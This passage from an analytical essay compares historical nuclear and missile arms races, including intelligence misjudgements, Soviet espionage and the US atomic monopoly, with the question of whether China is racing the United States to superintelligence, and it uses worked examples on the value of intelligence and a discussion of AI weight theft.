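American spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, covered far more of it. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States had been preparing to catch up with the Soviet Union, but Ellsberg gives the true number as four Soviet missiles, all at a single site, against about 40 American ICBMs.

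The United States had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. In the mid-1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the bomber that had caused most of the alarm. Soviet leaders misjudged the United States too. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but they assumed that the Americans would cheat, and in the 1970s they built the largest such programme in history.

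States sometimes underestimate their rivals, too. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need far longer than the four years it took to build its own atomic bomb. States seem to be bad at judging secret programmes in general, not just prone to exaggerating the threat.

### Were the decisions mistaken, or only the beliefs?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, brought these cases together in a 2022 essay for people worried about AI. He concluded that the Manhattan Project and the American rush to build ICBMs both rested on a mistake, since neither rival was sprinting. He argued that their main effect was to bring forward the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. He fears that well-meaning people will make the same mistake and push the United States into a sprint for AGI against a Chinese project that doesn't exist.

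Belfield is right that the beliefs were false, but a decision based on a false belief can still be a good one. In 1942 nobody in Washington could have known what Speer's physicists were telling him, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Belfield himself says the scientists were arguably right to join the Manhattan Project, given what they knew. A better criticism is that almost nobody reconsidered when the evidence changed.

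By the time it changed, the bomb had acquired other purposes. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind as the target. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a group of congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. That June he told some of them that it *had been* in one, but the work continued at full speed. Perfect intelligence about Germany therefore probably would not have stopped the project in 1944, though it might have made a difference in early 1942, before the Army had begun building its factories.

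The missile build-up is harder to excuse, because there were reasons to doubt the estimates of Soviet missiles from the start. Analysts were largely estimating how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and had little evidence of how many they were building. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, and officials set aside lower ones from the Army and Navy. Fear of Soviet missiles had started the American build-up, but nobody had made that fear a condition for continuing it. The United States kept building after satellite photographs settled the question, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a newer type of ICBM.

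Governments can stop developing a weapon, as Nixon did with biological weapons. American commanders had little use for those, but they very much wanted the bomb and the missiles. Companies and governments would likewise want more capable AI even without a rival, so proof that China was not racing might not slow the United States down much.

### What is better intelligence worth?

An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible government may race against a rival that isn't racing. Suppose a sprint brings a loss of 20 units, counting both the money spent and the danger of getting a risky technology sooner. Suppose also that letting a rival win brings a loss of 100, and that a sprint always prevents this. The table shows the loss in each outcome.

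| | Rival is racing | Rival is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 20 | 20 |
| Hold back | 100 | 0 |

If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is racing, holding back has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Sprinting has a loss of 20, so the government should sprint, as it should whenever it puts the chance above 20%. At 30%, the rival will turn out not to be racing in seven cases out of ten, but sprinting will still have been the right decision in all of them.

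Now suppose a perfect spy tells the government whether its rival is racing before the government decides whether to sprint. It then sprints only if the rival is racing, so its expected cost falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6. The spy is worth 20 − 6 = 14 units, or 70% of the cost of a sprint.

Real spies make mistakes. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of racing, and spies detect a race 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 20% of the time when the rival is not racing. They will raise an alarm with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and miss a race with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the government loses 20 units by sprinting and 100 by missing a race, sprinting only after an alarm gives it an expected loss of 0.41 × 20 + 0.03 × 100 = 11.2. Without spies it would always sprint and lose 20, so the spies are worth 8.8 units. Spies who always raise the alarm, perhaps because their employer wants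 more missiles, are worth nothing, since the government would have sprinted anyway.

Timing matters just as much. If the perfect spy reports only after the government has spent three-quarters of the money, the report saves at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 units, and it saves nothing if the government will carry on regardless of what the spy finds. Goudsmit's discovery came five months after employment on the Manhattan Project had peaked, and Groves had no intention of stopping.

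The example leaves out measures that help whether or not the rival is racing. In 1957 the United States could have protected its ability to retaliate by dispersing its bombers and putting missiles on submarines, without matching a Soviet force that did not exist. Better security for AI model weights would similarly be useful against any thief, and an American government could pay for it without first deciding what China wants.

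### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China is certainly competing with the United States in AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is sprinting to reach superintelligence first. People who disagree about the "AI race" often mean different things by it.

China's published plans do not describe such a sprint. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed Washington but did not refer to superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their best models,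 which would be odd in a race for exclusive possession.

Some Chinese companies, like some American ones, want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long described AGI as his goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was working towards superintelligence. This doesn't show that the Chinese state has the same goals, but the state could back these companies heavily if its policy changed.

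Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories have far less capital than American ones and work hard to get more out of limited computing power. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would make between 62,000 and 160,000 top-grade chip equivalents in 2026. American production would be about 6.89 million, so Huawei's would be only about 1% to 2% of that. Chinese companies can also buy, rent or smuggle foreign chips, so domestic production understates what they have. These figures are still useful, as the absence of German factories was to the British in 1943, because a government would find it much harder to hide an industry large enough to win a computing race than to hide its intentions.

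Feith reads the same figures differently. He thinks that China is racing, that a lack of chips is holding it back, and that the United States should therefore keep restricting them. Chinese companies' complaints support his claim about the lack of chips. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the policy analyst Lindsay Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem had never been money, only the bans on advanced chips. If China is interested in cheap, practical AI because chips are scarce, it may lose that interest once it can get enough of them.

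China's chip policy, however, doesn't fit well with a sprint to superintelligence. At the end of July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over an alleged security risk. Nvidia denied the allegation, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), which predicted bans on government purchases and a harder push for self-sufficiency. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within two or three years would probably take every foreign chip it could get. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to secure a supply that Washington can't cut off. That makes sense if it isn't racing to superintelligence, but also if it expects the race to last decades.

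American chip policy also doesn't fit an all-out race. In 2025, as Axios reported, the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues point out that it later allowed exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. A Chinese analyst could conclude from these sales that the United States isn't racing either, despite President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

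Several American writers think the challenge from China is serious, whatever its stated plans. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, reports on a congressional hearing about chip smuggling and the theft of American AI technology, and expects the contest to intensify. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and the other between two superpowers. Smuggling and theft show that Chinese organisations badly want American technology. But they would also want it for factories and ordinary software, so this is only weak evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

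In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, Burnham and Fixler (2025) argue that the American bomb came from decades of investment in science and openness to foreign talent, as well as a three-year crash programme. They think China is now applying that lesson with steady funding and a focus on talent. If they are right, people who look for a secret Chinese crash programme could miss a serious competitor that doesn't need one.

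On balance, the evidence to late 2026 suggests that China is competing hard in AI but that its government is not sprinting to superintelligence. That judgement could go out of date quickly. Germany's decision of 1942 lasted because Germany lost the war three years later. Soviet restraint in 1961 lasted only until Soviet engineers had better missiles, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, and for unusual movements of computing power and government money. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and correctly guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. If Chinese companies suddenly stopped releasing their best models and the state began pooling their chips, that would be similar evidence of a sprint.

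### Who benefits from talk of a race?

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that US-associated actors have created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

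In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this with "When the Chips Are Down", a study of how technology companies use the China argument. One co-author describes its findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War".

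People have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China would mortgage America's future. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, replied that some sales were good because they would spread American technology around the world. Senator Ted Cruz argued at the same event that beating China should take priority over regulation. Lawfare describes lobbyists using the race to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws. People cite the same rival to support selling chips, banning their sale and blocking state laws, so the rival probably doesn't determine their positions.

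But none of this shows that the threat is false. Compton had an interest in exaggerating the German threat, and he would have been right if Speer had chosen differently. People who profit from a warning may also know the most about the subject, and some of them clearly believe the warning. The export controls Amodei argues for would cut American chipmakers off from a large market, and Anthropic would gain from them less directly than Scale gains from defence contracts. The study gives good reason to check companies' claims about China against independent evidence, as the Air Force's missile estimates needed checking, but it can't replace that evidence.

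### Can talk of a race create one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals less willing to talk to each other and makes caution look like surrender. It can also start the race it describes. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the think tank CNAS, similarly argues that the arms-race story itself creates new risks.

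Some evidence suggests that this has begun to happen. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) traces how Washington's concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from anyone misusing advanced AI to China reaching AGI first. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls and China's responses drive each other. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

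This evidence is mostly about what the United States did, not what Americans said. China had also been trying to make its own chips long before 2022, and its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before most of the American rhetoric about AGI. But the belief that China was racing helped produce the controls, so the talk had an indirect effect. Nobody has shown that speeches and advertisements alone changed Chinese policy.

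Even a modest risk of provoking a rival can change the decision, though. Suppose that in the earlier example a sprint would push a rival that had not been racing into a dangerous race, raising the loss from sprinting in that case from 20 to 40. The expected loss from a sprint rises to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 34. The expected loss from holding back is still 30, so the government should now hold back, although its estimate of the rival hasn't changed. The value of the perfect spy also rises, from 14 units to 24.

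## How long did the American nuclear monopoly last, and what ended it?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Hardly anyone in Washington expected it to end so soon. On 20 September 1949, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb (Burr, 2009). By then an American weather plane had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

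### Predictions of a Soviet bomb

*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects predictions that soldiers, scientists and politicians made during the monopoly. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by Donald Steury (2005), traces the intelligence agencies' predictions.

| Date of prediction | Who made it | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Groves | 1952–1955, at a peacetime pace |
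| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | General Groves | 1960–1965, if it worked in secret |
| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | The CIA's predecessor | 1950–1953 |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer | Not "for a long time to come" |
| July 1948 | British intelligence | By January 1951 |
| July 1949 | American intelligence agencies jointly | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

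Groves had directed the Manhattan Project, but his estimates of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb were among the worst. In November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a leading country working in secret would need 15 to 20 years, or five to seven with American, British and Swiss help. When the chairman asked whether this was a guess, Groves said it was, and that the right figure might be 40 or 50 years.

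Groves had consulted people who were well placed to judge. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a meeting on 1 June 1945 at which the heads of American companies that had built the bomb factories assessed Soviet industry. The president of DuPont thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated ten years for a plant to enrich uranium by gas diffusion, with half of that time needed for the delicate barriers inside it. Another DuPont man had told Groves that workers at a Moscow ammonia plant let the machinery "pound itself to death". In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

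Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them capable of designing a bomb. They predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb more accurately than Groves did, but Gordin denies that they understood the problem better. The obstacles Groves had pointed to, such as scarce uranium and ruined factories, were the ones that slowed the Soviet programme. Groves was wrong because he based his estimate on what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances, and Stalin was willing to force it to do much more.

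Throughout the American monopoly, a popular estimate was that the Soviet Union would have the bomb in five years, and people kept saying five years as time passed. Some meant five years to a first test and others meant five years to a usable stockpile, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

The intelligence agencies made a different mistake, underestimating how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had. They knew that the United States and Britain had bought nearly all the world's known high-grade ore, and they estimated Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys. In early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside the nuclear industry, and this much could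 produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noted that the shipments seemed to imply two large reactors, but they decided that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore to run them and kept their old estimate. Steury explains that Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

The July 1949 estimate shows how little the agencies knew about the Soviet programme even eight weeks before the test. In a covering note, a State Department official wrote that the agencies had reliable intelligence for the first time, rather than educated guesses. This intelligence proved that the Soviet Union was making heavy water for one kind of reactor. He added that there were not even low-grade rumours of Soviet graphite pure enough for the other main kind, the graphite reactor, which produced the plutonium for the Soviet bomb.

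### What set the pace of the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union already had an atomic programme by 1945. A RAND report described by Time concluded that Soviet atomic research had begun at about the same time as American research. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord dates the official programme to 1939. It lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941. It revived in 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, with only about 20 scientists and 30 other staff.

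Hiroshima turned this small project into a national one. Until then, a government could not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, and if it gave up halfway it would have nothing to show for the money. Ord considers it one of the Manhattan Project's most important secrets that a bomb could be built, and the United States revealed this by using one. Within weeks, Stalin ordered an all-out effort and put Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, in charge.

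Uranium was the main constraint on the Soviet project. American ore could contain 50% uranium or more, while Soviet engineers often had to work with 1% or 2%. Soviet troops found stocks in Germany that, according to Kurchatov, brought forward the first Soviet plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. Mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia then supplied more, and prospectors searched Central Asia. Stalin also stripped factories from Central and Eastern Europe for the chemical industry the project needed. He could do all this while his own people went hungry, without having to fear unrest.

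The American government itself gave the Soviets some help by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, on 12 August 1945. Groves wanted the report because thousands of scientists were about to leave the project and start talking. Once the government had published what they could discuss, he could prosecute anyone who revealed more. The report covered uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium production but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. Ord thinks Soviet leaders learned little from it that they hadn't already learned from their spies, though it confirmed reports they had not fully trusted. It was probably more useful to the thousands of Soviet engineers who never saw any spy's report and needed a textbook.

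The first edition had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission produces a gas that absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. Censors removed the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, noticed the deletion and realised that the problem mattered.

### What the spies passed on

There were two ways to make an atomic bomb, and spies helped the Soviet Union mainly by pointing it to the better one. The first uses uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is enormously expensive. The second uses plutonium, which forms in a reactor fueled with natural uranium and can be extracted chemically fairly cheaply. Soviet physicists had concluded in 1940 that a reactor would not run without enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture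 of uranium and moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. In March 1943 they learned from espionage that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium, and almost immediately worked out for themselves that they could build one by spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator. The same month they learned that such reactors would make plutonium for a bomb.

American physicists published a paper in 1940 that pointed towards plutonium. Soviet scientists noticed it only in 1943, after learning from spies why it mattered.

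Plutonium has a drawback. It starts to react so readily that two pieces fired together, as in the Hiroshima bomb, would blow themselves apart before most of the metal could explode. The scientists at Los Alamos solved this by implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. This was the hardest part of the design, and several people at Los Alamos gave it away:

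- Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, worked on the bomb there from 1941 and at Los Alamos from August 1944. He passed on a very detailed account of the implosion bomb, and according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a full plan in October 1945.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist aged 19, approached a Soviet representative in New York in October 1944. He described the implosion bomb and how to purify plutonium.
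- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied details of the shaped explosives and of the initiator, the part at the centre that starts the reaction.

The Soviets also had spies in Britain and Canada. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret bomb study in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw its results. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, handed over samples of uranium. One Soviet official put the total material from spies at 10,000 typed pages.

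The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Both Fuchs and Hall had supplied the design, which made it less likely that American intelligence had planted it. This reassured project leaders who had reason to think they would be killed if the test failed. Using plutonium also weakened the Anglo-American attempt to monopolise uranium, because the ore the Soviet Union had was adequate for reactors but would have yielded uranium-235 far more slowly.

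### How much time did espionage save?

The usual estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program one to two years. Burr gives this figure, citing David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb. Ord cites a two-year estimate by the historian Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on the Soviet Union having learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than from the Smyth Report in August 1945. The newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* says that Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, also estimated one to two years in November 1950, though he was speaking only of Fuchs. Dean had no access to Soviet records, so his figure adds little to the historians' estimates.

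The plutonium tip probably saved at most the 29 months of Rhodes's gap, since a programme with 20 scientists could do little with the idea until the war ended. The implosion design may have saved even less time. The first Soviet production reactor did not start up until June 1948, so Soviet designers would have spent most of the monopoly waiting for plutonium anyway, and could have used those years to work out their own design.

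There is good evidence that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without espionage. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a second bomb, which its physicists had designed themselves. It was lighter than the first, which they had copied, and at 38 kilotons it was nearly twice as powerful. Building the copy must have taught them something, but without spies they probably wouldn't have needed much longer than this. The first Soviet test would then have come in 1950 or 1951, roughly when Szilard, Bethe, Seitz and British intelligence had predicted, and the monopoly would have lasted five or six years.

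Britain's experience also suggests that secrets were not the main obstacle. The British scientists at Los Alamos, who included Fuchs, went home knowing much of what he had passed to Moscow. Britain still didn't test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. It began its weapons programme later and spent far less on it.

A year or two could still have mattered. Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South, which began only ten months after the test.

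### Why secrecy failed against an ally

Groves had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy since 1942, and the project's security was supposed to keep the Soviets out. But the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany on America's side, and the United States was sending it huge quantities of equipment and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officials jokingly called the spies' material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease shipments. They also asked openly for a kilogram of purified uranium, and the Americans deliberately sent some that was impure.

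The alliance made it easier for spies to justify their actions. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, and some agents were offended when offered money. Hall thought that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with the bomb, and that Moscow needed to keep up because others would have it anyway. Soviet intelligence had also been recruiting left-wing students for years, most successfully at Cambridge.

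The project needed good physicists too much to turn them away because of their politics. Fuchs arrived with a British delegation, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Several agencies shared the job of catching spies but did not cooperate well. The project's leaders also cared more about keeping Congress away than about stopping espionage. In 1943 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, to leave the Hanford plant alone. Truman learned what the plant was for only when he became president.

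Secrecy also limited discussion inside the project. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman to consider the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb on Japan without first telling it the terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him.

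American secrecy kept information about the Manhattan Project from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union, and the officials guarding that information did not know the Soviets had obtained it. As late as July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, CIA analysts did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from penetrating the project.

### The thermonuclear lead

The race to the hydrogen bomb gives a second measure of how long an American lead lasted. The United States tested its first full thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. Its lead was nine months if the Soviet test of August 1953 counts as equivalent, or three years if only the Soviet test of November 1955 does.

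The first Soviet hydrogen bomb can be dated to either 1953 or 1955. The device tested in 1953 used fusion and was small enough for an aircraft to carry, while the American device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons and needed a refrigeration plant. But the 1953 bomb got most of its energy from fission, and its design could not be scaled up much further. It released about 400 kilotons, against more than 10,000 for the American device. In a two-stage weapon, radiation from a fission explosion compresses separate fusion fuel, and the explosion can be made almost as large as the designer likes. Burr, in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, reports that American analysts identified the late-1955 test as the first Soviet test of a two-stage weapon.

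The later date better shows who had mastered the physics. But a government worried about attack would care more about when its rival had a bomb it could drop, and by that measure the United States had little if any lead. The Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft in 1955, and the United States first did so in May 1956.

Spies also contributed much less this time. Fuchs left Los Alamos in August 1946, and American scientists did not work out the two-stage design until 1951. He knew only an earlier hydrogen bomb design that did not work. Soviet physicists found the two-stage principle largely by themselves, yet they were only about three years behind because they now had reactors, trained staff and the government's full support.

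### Would AI secrets be easier to keep?

Ord uses the spies' success to argue against a suggestion that developers build more powerful AI first and solve its safety problems just before it reaches general intelligence. He thinks even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would probably lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The rivals would then be just behind it, leaving almost no time for safety work at the end, so he concludes that researchers need to do that work while they develop the AI. He recognises that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it had an unusual supply of communist volunteers. But he thinks other beliefs, such as a commitment to open technology, could motivate leaks in future.

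The atomic case does not quite support the inference that if ideas leak, rivals will be close behind. Beria had the plans for the plutonium bomb three months after Trinity, but his scientists did not test their copy until almost four years later, because the Soviet Union still had to build the industry to produce it. Whether the leader in AI would keep any lead after a theft of its secrets depends on what else the thief would need.

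Theft is a much greater threat to the leader in AI than it was to the leader in nuclear weapons, because someone who steals a model's weights needs no factory and can make as many copies as there are computers to run them. No Soviet spy could have stolen anything comparable. Even a stolen bomb would have given the Soviet Union only one bomb and no means of making another. A thief can also run the stolen model before anyone has fixed its safety problems, including problems the original developer had planned to spend months on.

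Know-how is harder to steal than weights. A thief can't learn from the weights how developers chose the training data, which experiments failed or what the developers plan to try next. Spies could copy some of this from documents, as they copied 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project, but much know-how is judgement that people acquire by working with more experienced colleagues. A thief may therefore be unable to build the model's successor without hiring people who built the model.

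Chips have something like the role that uranium had in the 1940s, because neither can be copied over a network. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the model. If the model's value lies in doing vast amounts of research, the leader keeps most of its advantage. If progress were proportional to computing power, a rival with a tenth as much would take six months to do what the leader could do in less than three weeks, so the leader could pause for safety work without losing its lead, even after a theft. But if a few copies are enough to find a flaw in an enemy's network, the leader loses its advantage as soon as a rival steals the weights.

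The uranium monopoly also shows how a leader can overestimate this kind of protection. American analysts missed the ore deposits in the Urals and underestimated how far the Soviet Union could get with low-grade ore once it knew about plutonium. A stolen training method that needed much less computing power could similarly weaken a lead in chips.

Ord's claim that there would be almost no time is therefore too strong for a leader with far more computing power than its rivals, but about right for one whose stolen model would be dangerous on a small number of chips. A developer can't be sure beforehand which position it will be in, so it has good reason to follow his advice and not leave safety work until the end.

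## What did the nuclear monopoly let the United States do?

In August 1945 the United States had a proven atomic bomb and no nuclear rival, but almost no arsenal. It spent most of the next four years building an arsenal, so its monopoly was nearly over by the time it could have fought an atomic war on a significant scale.

### The stockpile

The number of bombs was so secret that even most of Congress did not know it. Senator Brien McMahon was the main author of the law that had put the bombs under civilian control, yet in a 1949 speech he asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech.

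The Department of Energy has published the official totals in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, by the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher numbers. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, since NRDC counts at the end of each year and the official counts seem to date from the summer.

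| Year | Official stockpile | Official combined yield (kilotons) | NRDC stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

Two years into the monopoly, the United States had 13 bombs by the official count. Many scientists had left Los Alamos after the war, and engineers had shut down one of the three plutonium reactors at Hanford to preserve it because its graphite was swelling. Production recovered in 1948, when tests in the Pacific proved designs that made more bombs from the same amount of material. The 1949 count was 170 bombs, 120 more than the year before.

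Even these figures overstate how ready the early arsenal was, because the bombs were stored as parts. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held enough parts for seven complete bombs, none of them assembled. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), it took 39 men more than two days to put together one bomb. Three such teams would have needed over a month to assemble 50. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and to load it, a crew lowered it into a pit, rolled the aircraft over the top and hoisted it into the bomb bay.

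Until 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, all B-29s from a single base in New Mexico. They could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, so war plans relied on airfields in places such as Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. The crews weren't ready either. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. He later wrote that not one aircraft had completed the mission as planned.

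The conversion time was therefore about as long as the lead. But the United States remained superior after the first Soviet test, because the Soviet Union still had to build an arsenal. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953, according to the Department of Energy, and could have done the Soviet Union far more damage in those years than at any time during the monopoly.

### The Harmon Report

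In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two from each service, led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon. The committee answered in a top-secret report, Harmon, Rice and colleagues' *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), usually known as the Harmon Report.

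The committee examined the opening attack in Trojan, the current war plan. If the Soviet Union started a war, American bombers would strike 70 urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. Rosenberg puts the number of bombs at 133, more than twice what the country had owned in the summer before the plan was approved. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the chiefs had assigned the chances of delivery to a separate study. Its damage estimate is therefore close to a best case for the attacker.

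On that assumption, the committee expected:

- a 30 to 40% loss of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could eventually repair unless further attacks followed
- severe damage to oil refineries, with a rapid shortage of aviation fuel
- up to 2.7 million dead and another 4 million casualties, among 28 million people in the target cities

The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm what most Soviet citizens had heard from their government about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. Some people might turn against the regime, but too few to matter unless Allied armies arrived quickly to help them. The committee also thought the attack would not seriously hinder the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though the army would slow down later as it ran out of fuel and equipment.

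This was plausible because the Soviet Union had kept fighting Germany and won despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's estimate. It had also kept fighting while German troops occupied the regions that had produced more than half of its coal.

Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb the only means of doing rapid, serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. They valued it as a way to help win a long war that would also need armies, navies and allies. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they described the psychological conclusions as informed opinion on a controversial subject. The services were competing for money, and the Navy had an interest in doubting what Air Force bombers could achieve. The committee had equal numbers from each service, so its report was likely to be a compromise.

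The secrecy that frustrated McMahon also affected the planning. The intelligence officers who had predicted the Soviet campaigns said they had left atomic bombs out of their forecast because nobody had told them the timing, scale or effectiveness of possible atomic attacks. The United States had gone almost four years without an estimate that combined its main advantage, the bomb, with the campaigns it expected the Soviets to fight.

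### What did the monopoly achieve in diplomacy?

Deterrence uses threats to stop a state from acting, while compellence uses them to make a state change what it is already doing. American leaders hoped at first that the bomb would help with compellence. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and made no important concessions. Stalin went on to install communist governments across Eastern Europe, ending with Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

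Truman never threatened to use the bomb to force Soviet troops out of northern Iran, as Perkovich (2017) points out in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. The troops had stayed there after the war and left in the spring of 1946, and Truman later suggested that he had forced them out with such a threat.

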